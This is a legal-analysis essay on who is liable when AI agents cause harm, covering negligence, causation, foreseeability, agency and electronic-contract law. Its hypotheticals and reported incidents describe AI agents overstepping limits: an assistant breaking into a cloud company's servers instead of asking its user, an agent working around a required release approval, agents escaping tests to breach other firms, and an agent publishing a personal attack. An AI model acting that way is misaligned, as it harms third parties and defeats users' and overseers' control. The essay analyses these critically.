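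At midnight Z, the cloud company that hosts the document, is down for maintenance. The assistant breaks into Z's servers to get the details, although Z's security meets the industry standard. Z loses money and suffers more downtime. The break-in also exposes other people's documents, and some of them lose money to identity thieves. The assistant's written reasoning shows that it rated the break-in as high-impact and would normally have asked Alice first, but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

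### Who owed a duty of care

The absence of a human decision changes very little about whether a deployer owes a duty of care. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the Taskforce's example of a radiologist, who owes her patient a duty of care whether or not she uses AI to read the scan. The wholesaler likewise owed other people whatever care it would have owed if a clerk had placed the orders.

The duty is less certain further up the supply chain. The developer of a narrow tool, such as one that reads scans, may owe the patient a duty if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The Taskforce thinks the developer of a foundation model (a general-purpose model that other companies build on) is unlikely to owe a duty when the harm comes from a use that was unforeseeable or that nobody had tested enough.

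A&O Shearman calls companies between a model's developer and the end customer the "squeezed middle", because their customers may hold them liable while the developer accepts no liability to them. The supplier of the wholesaler's AI agent is in this position. It built a narrow tool for spending other people's money, so it can't plausibly argue that a loss from a wrong price was unforeseeable.

The Taskforce also suggests that a developer is more likely to have taken on a duty if it has already sent updates to deal with risks. This seems to penalise developers for sending updates, but A&O Shearman argues that stopping is riskier, since the developer may owe the duty anyway and would then be in breach.

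Alice's case is difficult because Y has no relationship with Z. Members of IMDA's group generally agreed that harm to Z was foreseeable, but they doubted that the two companies were close enough for Y to owe Z a duty of care. If Y owes Z a duty, it seems to owe one to everybody whose systems a browser can reach. A possible answer is that companies like Y intend mass use of their products and know that people expect them to fix security problems. Some members also argued that a company with more control over an AI agent is legally closer to the people the agent might harm.

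The grower who shipped perishable goods to the wholesaler may also have trouble suing the supplier, because courts in England and most American states are reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as an unpaid invoice, unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant.

### Looking for an earlier breach

If nobody chose to place the wrong orders, a court has to examine the choices that made them possible. For the wholesaler's AI agent, they would probably include these:

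| Earlier choice | Who probably made it | What a court would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Supplier | Why the AI agent relied on one price feed and compared it with nothing |
| Permissions | Wholesaler | Why it could commit $6 million a day without a ceiling |
| Testing | Supplier, and the wholesaler before launch | Whether anyone had tried it on a faulty price feed |
| Monitoring | Wholesaler | Why four hours of overpaying set off no alarm |
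| Disclosure | Developer and supplier | Whether they knew of this kind of error and told the wholesaler |

IMDA's group analysed Alice's case in much the same way, asking what each party controlled. The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions, added safeguards against illegal acts and disclosed known gaps, such as how often the model fails to ask for confirmation. Y could have tested for those gaps and added a way for users to approve actions. The maker of the browser tool had a good defence because the tool had correctly carried out every click it received.

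The group proposed judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She had told the assistant to ask first, which is probably more than most users would do. A duty to watch the assistant constantly would defeat the purpose of having one, and would have required her to stay up until midnight.

Alice's safeguard was only a sentence in a prompt. Y could have enforced it with ordinary code, so that the assistant couldn't take certain kinds of action without a click from her. In a real incident described to the group, an AI agent had fixed a bug in a company's software and needed the head of engineering to approve the release, but he was off work in another time zone. The agent found a workaround and released the fix anyway. A supplier that knows about incidents like this will struggle to show that a written instruction to the model was a reasonable safeguard by itself.

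It's harder to say how many safeguards are enough. A developer can almost always add another rule or run another test, and IMDA's group could not identify a point at which reasonable care requires no more. The Taskforce would look to industry guidance, expert evidence and how the company chose and tested the model. These sources will be limited for a while, since few disputes have reached the courts and practice changes every few months.

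The Taskforce considers professionals likely to be negligent if they fail to put a human in the loop to oversee an AI system's outputs. That makes sense for a lawyer who has an afternoon to check one document, but it would be a poor rule for 3,000 orders a day. IMDA's group preferred to reserve human approval for significant decisions and to monitor routine ones for exceptions.

Htin's work on inattentive reviewers supports much of the case against nominal checkpoints. Htin would make the quality of human oversight part of the standard of care, so that a company couldn't meet the standard just by employing a reviewer. Courts can arguably consider that quality under the existing standard, because a court that hears a clerk had sixteen seconds per order can conclude that the clerk was not a serious precaution. An explicit requirement might still help, because a jury could otherwise be impressed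 by a log showing that every order was approved.

The proposal is less useful when a company has sensibly decided not to have a reviewer. The wholesaler's main choice was between paying people to check orders and paying for software to cap them. If courts focus on how well people oversee AI agents, companies may pay for reviewers when a cap would have done more good.

### The Hand test for the missing limit

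Under Judge Hand's formula from the *Anna C* case, a precaution is required if its burden (B) is less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a night like the one with the 900 wrong orders has a 2% chance of happening each year, and the limit costs $20,000 a year to run.

- Without a limit, the expected loss is 2% × $1,350,000 = $27,000 a year.
- With a limit that stops the AI agent at $51,000, it is 2% × $51,000 = $1,020 a year.
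- The limit therefore saves $25,980 a year, which is more than the $20,000 it costs.

On these figures, the wholesaler was negligent to go without the limit, but not to go without full review. Full review costs $750,000 a year, and even reviewers who never missed anything would save only the expected loss of $27,000. If the limit is already in place, they would save at most $1,020.

The result for the limit is fairly close. If false alarms cost the wholesaler another $6,000 a year in empty shelves and lost sales, the burden rises to $26,000 and the limit is no longer worth having at 2%, though no court would decide a case on a $20 difference between two estimates. The result for full review is much more robust because its cost is nearly 28 times its benefit.

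The wholesaler mostly harmed itself, and nobody is liable to themselves in negligence. Its failure to set a limit would matter if it sued the supplier. Similarly, the bargee's absence reduced what the *Anna C*'s owner could recover for the sinking. In England this is contributory negligence, which the Taskforce explains can reduce a claimant's damages but never eliminate them. One of the Taskforce's examples is a user who fails to intervene when errors first emerge.

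A court would probably apply the same calculation to the supplier's conduct. If the supplier could build a limit into the product for $20,000 a year and had 50 customers like the wholesaler, the cost would be $400 per customer a year. Each customer would still have to supply a forecast and deal with false alarms, but a supplier that sold a purchasing AI agent without any way to set a limit would struggle to defend that choice.

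### When nobody knows the probability

The 2% is invented, and in practice nobody is likely to have a good estimate of P. The AI agent may be a few months old, the model behind it may have changed twice since launch, and companies don't usually publish their bad nights. It's still possible to work out how high P would need to be for each precaution to pay for itself:

break-even P = B ÷ (loss without the precaution − loss with it)

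For the limit, this is $20,000 ÷ $1,299,000, or about 1.5% a year, which is one such night every 65 years. For full review, it is $750,000 ÷ $1,350,000, or about 56% a year, which is one about every 22 months. If the actual rate is between those two, the wholesaler should have a limit but doesn't need full review. To justify having no limit, it would have to argue that its new AI agent would misread prices for hours at a time less often than once every 65 years.

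A court can also ask what a reasonable firm would have found out. The wholesaler could have learned something about P from near misses in the log, complaints from the supplier's other customers and a few trial runs with a faulty price feed. Not having looked is a weak excuse, because the standard of care covers what the firm should have known as well as what it knew.

The formula works less well when L is also unknown. A purchasing AI agent can't lose more than it can spend, but an assistant with a browser might do almost anything a person can do online. Narrow permissions put an upper bound on L, so a deployer doesn't have to guess how bad an unforeseen error might be.

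### Whether the missing precaution would have helped

A claimant who proves a breach must also show that, more likely than not, the loss would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the "but for" test, and they call the standard of proof the "balance of probabilities".

This is a serious problem for anyone whose complaint is that a human checkpoint was missing. Suppose that an AI agent wrongly deletes one customer's records and that a reasonable deployer would have had somebody approve deletions. The customer must show that the reviewer would probably have refused. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, only 13.6% refused a dangerous command. If a court took that as a guide, the claim would fail even though the deployer had been careless. (The deployer would be arguing that reviewers are nearly useless, which could be embarrassing if its sales material promises human review.)

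A reviewer has more chances to notice a repeated error like the wholesaler's, provided that the approval screen doesn't rely on the same misread feed.

The limit is much easier to argue about. It would have stopped the AI agent at the 34th wrong order, so its absence caused the other 866, which cost $1,299,000. A claimant who could allege either a missing reviewer or a missing limit should usually allege the missing limit.

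Several breaches may contribute to one loss. If the supplier's poor design and the wholesaler's missing limit were both necessary for the $1.35 million loss, both satisfy the "but for" test. English law has a more forgiving rule for some cases where no single breach was necessary or sufficient on its own. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that it can then be enough that a party's breach materially contributed to the damage. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this rule couldn't apply to AI.

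English courts went further in *Fairchild* (2002), which allowed a claim where nobody could prove scientifically whose breach had caused the injury. Proof that the defendant had materially increased the risk was enough. Courts haven't applied that rule outside personal injury, so neither the wholesaler nor Z should count on it.

### Proof from logs and model explanations

Some members of IMDA's group thought claimants would often find it nearly impossible to show what went wrong inside an AI agent. An expert can read ordinary code if the court makes the developer hand it over. With a trained model, the expert would also have to judge whether the training data was accurate and representative, and nobody can say definitively how many examples are enough. Other members thought courts routinely deal with difficult technical evidence.

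Both groups have a point, but the difficulty depends on whom the claimant is suing. To prove that the model's developer was negligent, the wholesaler might well have to explain why the model misread the feed. The wholesaler can show that the supplier should have built in a limit just by proving that wrong orders went out and that a limit would have stopped them.

The most useful evidence will usually be the log of the AI agent's actions. Ordinary code writes this log, which can record each tool the agent used, the input data, the time and any approval. If the wholesaler's log shows that the correct price arrived in the feed and the agent then used a different one, that would largely clear the feed's provider.

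A model's account of its own reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is much less reliable. IMDA points out that the model generates this text in the same statistical way as its other output, so the account may not match the process that led to the act. If accurate, the account would help Alice, because it suggests that the assistant registered her instruction and disregarded it, so a better prompt would have made no difference. A court should be reluctant to decide the case on the model's account alone.

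The same text can be good evidence that Y could have had software pause the assistant before the break-in. The words "high-impact" had already appeared in the assistant's reasoning, and a monitor could have looked for them. Whether Y should have built such a monitor is a question about breach, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the reasoning caused the act.

The Taskforce expects English courts to help the claimant when a defendant's failure to keep records has left the facts uncertain. A court may draw inferences against the defendant or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. A deployer that deletes its logs after a week to save on storage therefore takes a legal risk.

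Experts can also rerun events with different inputs or safeguards to see what would have changed. An AI agent may behave differently each time, so one rerun proves little. But suppose an expert replays the wholesaler's night 200 times unchanged and 200 times with a check that compares the feed with last week's invoices. If the wrong orders go out in 180 replays without the check and 5 with it, the missing check very probably mattered. This works only if somebody has kept the inputs and can still run the same version of the model, which the developer may have retired by the time of the trial.

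### Blaming the AI agent

A defendant might admit that it was careless but argue that the AI agent's own decision was the real cause. When a person freely chooses to do harm, that choice often breaks the chain of causation between an earlier careless act and the loss. The Taskforce gives the example of a knife manufacturer, which isn't generally liable when a criminal injures somebody with one of its knives. It takes a similar view of AI misuse, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse.

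An AI agent's act could be said to break the chain of causation, as a human decision can, because the two are alike in some ways. *Legal Causation and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on private law, objects that companies could then avoid liability by using AI. In its "highly likely" conclusion, the Taskforce largely rejects the argument for England, except where acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

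In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46, which took effect at the start of 2026. It covers everyone from the developer to the deployer.

The section leaves other defences alone. A defendant may still:

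- raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability;
- present evidence that some other person or entity was at fault.

If the wholesaler sued in California, AB 316 would bar the supplier from defending itself by saying that the AI agent, and not the supplier, had placed the orders. The supplier could still argue that the wholesaler should have set a limit, or that nobody could have foreseen this type of loss. The wholesaler would still have to prove negligence, because AB 316 doesn't create liability without fault.

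Some arguments will be hard to classify. A defendant cannot argue that "the AI agent acted on its own", but can probably offer "we could not have foreseen that the AI agent would do this" as evidence about foreseeability. Defence lawyers will presumably use the second wording, and Californian courts will have to decide how much difference the change in wording makes.

### How a jury split the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

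An American jury has already returned a large verdict in a case about a machine whose human supervisor wasn't paying attention. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

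In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. The award against Tesla was $42.6 million in compensation for the two victims' losses and $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

The claimants argued that the car should have had three more features: a block on using Autopilot in places like the crash site, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Tesla's engineers and managers had made the decisions about these features long before the crash. The jury attributed most of the harm to the driver but still held Tesla responsible for a design that let him stop paying attention.

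The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), a brief from business groups supporting Tesla, reasonably objects that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that McGee was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator. The groups add that more automatic braking would have had its own risks, since cars sometimes brake for hazards that aren't there. Florida law does judge a design by what was technically possible when the company made the product. A supplier of purchasing AI agents would find it harder to make this argument about spending limits, because securities brokers have had to use preset limits for years.

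Judge Beth Bloom refused to set aside the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states want the court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would leave punitive damages of about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) challenges only the punitive award, arguing that the driver was mainly to blame and Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

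*Benavides* is only a rough guide for AI agents. The claim was about a defective product and inadequate warnings, not ordinary negligence, and the victims were bystanders with physical injuries. If a court did assign 33% of the wholesaler's loss to its supplier, the supplier's share would be $445,500, which the cap in their contract would reduce to $120,000.

### Which harms were foreseeable

Remoteness is where the case for existing law comes under the most strain. IMDA separates three things that a defendant might or might not have foreseen, and they matter at different stages:

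| What the defendant could foresee | Where it matters | Alice's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The risk that some harm would follow | Duty | Foreseeable, in the group's general view |
| The type of harm | Remoteness | Disputed |
| The manner in which it happened | Generally nowhere | Nobody needs to have foreseen a midnight break-in over a class booking |

The dispute about the type of harm is largely about how broadly to describe it. If the type is "financial loss", almost any company that sells an assistant with access to a credit card could foresee it. If it is "loss from breaking into a stranger's servers", Y can argue that this was a wild escalation from booking classes and restaurants. The choice of description may decide the case, but the law has no precise rule for making it.

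The Taskforce's exception adds to the uncertainty because it concerns "acts of the kind in question" rather than types of harm. Z's lost revenue may be a foreseeable type of harm while the break-in is an unforeseeable kind of act. The wholesaler's case doesn't raise this problem because the act (buying at a bad price) and the harm (losing money) were both predictable.

Some members of IMDA's group argued that unpredictability is itself foreseeable, because everybody in the business knows that AI agents do unexpected things, and that a company accepts the risk when it gives an AI agent more autonomy. This argument could make every loss foreseeable, and the remoteness rule would then exclude nothing. Other members replied that a court still needs a defined type of harm.

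The argument is more convincing as a point about breach. A company that knows only that something might go wrong can't tell which error to guard against, but it should still use precautions that work against errors it hasn't thought of, such as spending limits, narrow permissions and a reliable way to stop the AI agent. Even without predicting a break-in, Y could have seen that an assistant for restaurant bookings should not be able to attempt one.

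Foreseeability also changes as companies learn from accidents. IMDA's group finished its discussions in May 2026, before OpenAI's reported disclosure that July. Penningtons Law's *AI liability enters the real world* says OpenAI reportedly disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, without direct human instruction. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic breached other organisations during testing.

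Y could still argue that its consumer assistant was different from the systems in those tests. But courts judge foreseeability by what a reasonable company would have known at the time, so a developer whose AI agent breaks into somebody's servers in 2027 will find it much harder to call the break-in unforeseeable than one whose agent did so in 2025.

### When everyone took care

Even if the wholesaler had set its limit, the supplier had tested the AI agent properly, and the developer had disclosed the weaknesses it knew about, the agent would still place 34 wrong orders on a bad night and lose $51,000 before the software stopped it. Nobody would have been negligent. The Hand test doesn't require full review to prevent that remaining loss, because the review would cost $750,000 a year to save $1,020.

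Under negligence law, if nobody is at fault, then in the Taskforce's words, quoted by Freshfields, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". The wholesaler can treat its $51,000 loss as a cost of doing business, because it chose to use the AI agent and benefits from it on the other 364 nights. The rule is much harder to accept when the harm falls on Z and the people whose documents the assistant exposed, who got nothing from Alice's class.

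In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. That is a demanding test, since reasonable care doesn't eliminate the risk from cars or ladders either. The concern is more serious if AI agents run by careful companies often cause large losses to strangers, but there isn't yet enough evidence to say how often that happens.

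The two sides are closer than they first appear. Most of IMDA's group thought the common law could handle many cases, but worried about the cost of proving them and about accidents where nobody was at fault. The Taskforce acknowledges that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for more autonomous systems unless tort law develops. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement, also counts highly autonomous systems among the hardest problems.

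IMDA's group discussed strict liability as one response but did not agree on it. As an alternative, it suggested that whoever allocates a loss that was nobody's fault might consider what each party had disclosed, who benefited from the AI agent, whether relying on the agent was reasonable, and who had insurance.

A few claimants can already recover without showing that the defendant was careless. Under English law, for example, hospitals can't delegate their duty to protect their patients. The Taskforce concludes that a hospital trust could therefore be liable for a faulty AI diagnostic tool even if it had taken every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer. Z has no such relationship with Alice or Y, so Z would have to prove that somebody was at fault.

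## Deciding whether an AI agent's act counts as its user's

Z, the cloud company that Alice's assistant broke into, has to prove that somebody was careless. If a human employee had carelessly wiped Z's servers while doing an employer's work, Z could have claimed from the employer without showing that the employer itself was at fault. Attribution means treating an AI agent's act as the act of a person or company. If courts attributed AI agents' acts to deployers as readily as they hold employers liable for employees, claimants could avoid much of the work of finding an earlier breach.

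There are two questions: whether a deal the AI agent made binds the deployer, and whether the deployer must pay for a wrong the agent did. The answers can differ even when everyone involved is human. A broker with authority to sell a client's house can bind the client to a sale, but the client doesn't usually pay if the broker runs somebody over on the way to a viewing. An employer, by contrast, pays for a delivery driver's accident, but the driver has no authority to sell the employer's van.

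### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

A legal agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal. The principal must show that they want the agent to act for them (assent) and must have the right to direct the agent (control), and the agent must agree to the arrangement (consent). *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) takes this definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of American agency law.

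A deployer can easily assent to an AI agent acting for it, and it has some control because it can give the software instructions and switch it off. The problem is the AI agent's consent, because a legal agent who consents takes on duties of loyalty and care towards the principal and may have to pay for breaking them. An AI agent can produce the words "I agree", but it has no money and nobody can sue it.

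Whether an agent is a human or an AI can affect who bears the loss when something goes wrong. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a human legal agent who has permission to spend up to $100 on a delivery but spends $150. If the extra spending was unauthorised, the legal agent owes the extra $50. If an AI agent did the same, the deployer would have to absorb the $50 or look for a claim against the supplier.

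The *Restatement* therefore excludes software: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, says this appears to be the consensus but points out that "at present" leaves room for change. The *Restatement* cites only one article in support and none of the earlier scholars who disagreed, some of whom thought courts should treat a computer like a human legal agent whenever a business uses it like one.

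### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

People still turn to agency law because it has well-developed rules on when one person's deal binds another. The main rule is actual authority, which covers what the principal told the legal agent to do and what the legal agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted.

Desai and Riedl give the example of a manager who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The document must reach an office about 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although the postal service would have charged $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this, because a reasonable person would have understood that speed mattered more than price.

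Apparent authority exists when a principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that someone has authority to act for it. The doctrine protects outsiders who can't see what the principal said in private. If a company gives an employee the title of purchasing manager and honours her orders for a year, it can't refuse the next one on the grounds that it had privately told her to stop at $10,000. But the outsider has to rely on something the company did, and the manager's own assurance that she has authority isn't enough.

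Ratification is approval after the event. A principal who learns the important facts and then accepts the deal, in words or by keeping the benefit, is in the same position as if they had authorised it beforehand. They cannot ratify only part of the deal.

These rules would often let a deployer avoid a deal its AI agent made. If an AI agent were a legal agent and exceeded its authority, the deal would bind the deployer only if the deployer had created apparent authority or ratified the deal. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who objects that agency law stops being useful exactly where an AI system's speed and autonomy cause the most trouble.

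### How electronic-transaction law treats software

Long before AI agents, contract law took a simpler approach and treated the machine as its owner's tool. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English Court of Appeal reasoned that the owner of a car park ticket machine makes the offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, so the court did not need to consider whether the machine had consented.

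The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, takes the same approach. It calls software that acts without human review an "electronic agent", though the Act doesn't make it a legal agent. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine, so a business can't escape a deal merely because nobody looked at it.

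The drafters had ordinary programs in mind, but they anticipated software that could learn and change its own instructions. Their comments leave courts to interpret "electronic agent" with such software in mind. The more restrictive federal E-SIGN Act, which also applies in New York, protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and it doesn't explain when that is so.

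The error rules in Section 10 of the Uniform Act mostly help people who make a mistake while dealing with somebody else's software. An individual who orders 100 boxes instead of 10 from an automated shop may be able to cancel if the software "did not provide an opportunity for the prevention or correction of the error". The individual must also report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. A business whose own AI agent makes the mistake has no such right and must rely on its contract and the general law of mistake.

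In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action the user couldn't reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. This is a sensible compromise, because users bear the risk of their own software but counterparties can't exploit an obvious malfunction. The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

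### The Davos sponsorship

A dispute from early 2026 shows why it matters whether a court treats an AI agent as a legal agent or a tool. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts it from a *New York Times* report published that March. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people linked to the forum, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). When Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

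The *New York Times* story ends with that payment rather than a judgment, and a Swiss court might well have applied Swiss law. The American rules are still useful for working through the case.

If the AI agent were a legal agent, Heyneman would have a good argument that it lacked actual authority. He had asked for access to an event, and a reasonable assistant would have woken him, or waited until morning, before committing him to pay $31,000. The FedEx example is different because the assistant spent $75 more than necessary on a task the manager had clearly ordered. Yao similarly argues that a general request to arrange meetings shouldn't authorise a five-figure commitment.

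Apparent authority would depend on what Heyneman had done that the businessman could see. If he had given the AI agent his own email account, its messages would have looked like his own. If he had introduced it as an assistant that set up meetings, the businessman would have had less reason to think it could buy sponsorships. Ratification seems unlikely, because Heyneman refused the sponsorship when he learned of it, and the 4,000 euros looks more like a new, smaller deal than acceptance of the old one.

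If the AI agent were only a tool, its authority would hardly matter. The businessman would have received an offer or acceptance from Heyneman's software, much as if Heyneman had typed it himself. A person who signs a contract without reading it is usually bound, so to escape the contract Heyneman would need to show that the businessman knew, or should have known, that something had gone wrong.

The more a court treats an AI agent like a human assistant, the better the user's chance of escaping a bad deal, so a counterparty's lawyer would usually prefer to call the AI agent a tool. The user's advantage is a little surprising, since most people who compare AI agents to legal agents want to increase somebody's responsibility.

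### Whose knowledge counts after *Quoine*

When both sides use software, it may be unclear whether anyone knew about a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore case about cryptocurrency trades, the seller's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the program didn't have enough market data. An error at the exchange triggered the fallback, and the trades went through at about 250 times the market rate at the time.

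The majority asked what the programmer knew or believed between writing the program and the trades. He had chosen the fallback to protect his firm in a thin market, and the court didn't find that he had meant to profit from somebody else's mistake, so the trades stood. Lord Mance dissented. He thought it strange to consider only what the programmer knew before there was a mistake, and he thought the error would have been obvious to any reasonable trader.

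The majority's rule works because a person had chosen the number 10. With a large language model, nobody writes the price in advance. The developer trains the model, the supplier tells it to buy or sell, and the deployer gives it a goal. If a seller's AI agent accepted an absurd offer, a court could ask all three what they believed and find that none had thought about such an offer. Courts applying the rule would then nearly always find that nobody knew and let the deal stand.

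A court could make the rule workable by looking at the deployer's instructions. A seller that told its AI agent to accept any price, especially an obvious mistake, would have the guilty knowledge the majority was looking for. But most deployers will give ordinary instructions, such as "get the best price you can", which don't show that knowledge.

The AI agent's own log may be more revealing, for example if it contains the sentence "this buyer has probably misplaced a decimal point, so accept quickly". If a human employee had thought this, the law would usually treat the employer as knowing about the mistake. Kolt considers it an open scientific question what an AI agent "knows" and whether it reports this accurately, so a court would be unwise to treat the sentence as proof that the agent knew of the mistake. The court could still use it as evidence that the mistake was easy to spot.

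Under Lord Mance's approach, a court can judge how obvious an error was without finding that anyone noticed it. The UNCITRAL rule also lets a court consider what the other party should have known. This leaves businesses somewhat unsure whether a court will uphold a very good deal, but that seems tolerable if courts limit the exception to prices that are wildly wrong.

### Whether the wholesaler is bound to the grower

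The food wholesaler's AI agent offered $3,500 per order for goods worth $2,000, which was too much but not wildly so. Suppose the grower accepted 20 of the mistaken orders and shipped the goods. If those contracts bind the wholesaler, it owes $70,000.

| Route to a binding contract | What the grower would rely on | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent was the wholesaler's tool | The orders came from the wholesaler's own system, and the grower accepted them | Binding, unless the law of mistake applies |
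| Apparent authority, if a court treated the AI agent as a legal agent | The wholesaler had paid for thousands of earlier orders from the same AI agent | Probably binding |
| Ratification | The wholesaler knew the price and took delivery anyway | Binding for each order it accepted that way |

The wholesaler's best argument is under the law of mistake, but it isn't a strong one. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound when it meant the same price per skin. The buyer must have realised this mistake about the contract's terms, because the parties had been negotiating per skin, so the English court refused to enforce the deal.

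The wholesaler's mistake was instead about the market. The order correctly stated the $3,500 that its AI agent had chosen to offer. English law doesn't generally let a buyer out of a contract because the goods were worth less than it thought, even if the seller suspected this. American courts are also reluctant to undo contracts over mistakes about market conditions. The result might be different if the AI agent had read the feed correctly and then put an extra zero in the order.

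The grower may not have suspected anything. Prices of perishable goods are volatile, and a buyer might pay 75% more because another seller had failed to deliver. A grower that received 20 overpriced orders in one night has less excuse for not suspecting a problem than one that received a single order, but wholesalers sometimes need large amounts of lettuce.

If a court found no contract, the grower would probably recover only the market value of whatever the wholesaler kept, or $40,000 if it kept everything. If the wholesaler had turned the lorry away, the grower might recover nothing for goods that rotted on the way home.

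Enforcing the contracts seems fair because the wholesaler chose the AI agent and could have limited its spending, whereas the grower saw only a normal-looking order from a regular customer. This changes if the wholesaler has told its sellers the AI agent's spending limit, because a seller who knows the limit can't reasonably believe that a larger order is authorised.

### When the AI agent does a wrong

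In February 2026 a volunteer software maintainer rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. The agent reportedly responded by writing and publishing a personal attack on him. According to Yao, the person running the agent had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about the work, and hadn't read the post before it went out. The volunteer had no contract with anybody, so the agent's authority to make deals is irrelevant.

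If a human employee did something similar at work, the English doctrine of vicarious liability would cover it. Under this doctrine, an employer is liable for an employee's tort even if the employer took every care. The relationship must be employment or something close to it, and the wrong must be closely connected with what the employer engaged the employee to do.

Both conditions assume that somebody committed a tort. An AI agent isn't a person in law, so it owes nobody a duty and can't commit a tort, which leaves no liability for the employer to share. If a company replaces a clerk with an AI agent that makes the same mistake, a claimant who could have relied on the clerk's carelessness must now find carelessness elsewhere in the company. Kolt cites Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two American law professors, for the principle that nobody should get a lower duty of care by substituting software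 for a person.

The gap in liability is smaller than it looks when the company itself commits the wrong through its software. A business that lets an AI agent send emails in its name will find it hard to deny that it sent them. Courts can also find that the company was negligent in an earlier choice, and the Taskforce expects them to do so quite readily. But when a careful company's AI agent acts carelessly and causes an accident, vicarious liability would have helped the claimant, and it isn't available.

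Courts or legislators could extend employers' liability for their employees' acts to cover AI agents. Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, has proposed treating some algorithms like a company's employees. Courts would then have to decide when software has done wrong, and the obvious test is whether a careful person doing the same job would have acted that way. That test would be fairly easy to apply to an AI agent that pays an invoice twice, but much harder to apply to tasks that no person could do, such as comparing 10,000 prices in a minute.

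American law starts from a similar position, because the *Restatement* doesn't recognise software as a legal agent. Kolt points to another *Restatement* rule, which makes principals liable for their own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling a legal agent. Courts could readily adapt that rule to a company that chose an unsuitable AI agent or never checked its work. The claimant would still have to prove fault, because the rule concerns the company's own conduct.

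### Duties that a company cannot delegate

A non-delegable duty is a partial substitute for vicarious liability. The defendant may give the work to somebody else but remains responsible for whether they do it with reasonable care. In *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority could be liable for the contractor's negligence, even though it didn't employ the people supervising the lesson.

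Lord Sumption limited the duty to cases where the claimant is a patient, a child or somebody else especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant. The defendant must already have a relationship with the claimant that involves a positive duty to protect them, and the claimant must have no control over who does the work. The defendant must also have delegated part of that duty to a third party, which then performed it negligently.

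The Taskforce's example of a hospital with a faulty AI diagnostic tool has most of these features, but the last one needs adjusting because a diagnostic tool, unlike a contractor, can't be negligent. A court would have to either find the company behind the tool negligent or ask whether the diagnosis met the standard the patient was entitled to expect from a careful doctor. The second approach fits the purpose of the duty better, since the patient's position shouldn't depend on whether the hospital used a radiologist or a program.

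This exception won't help the grower, Z or the volunteer. None of them is in the defendant's care as a patient or pupil is, and courts have been careful not to let the exception cover ordinary business dealings.

### *Moffatt* and *Mobley*

Two North American cases often appear in discussions of attribution. Neither treats software as a legal agent.

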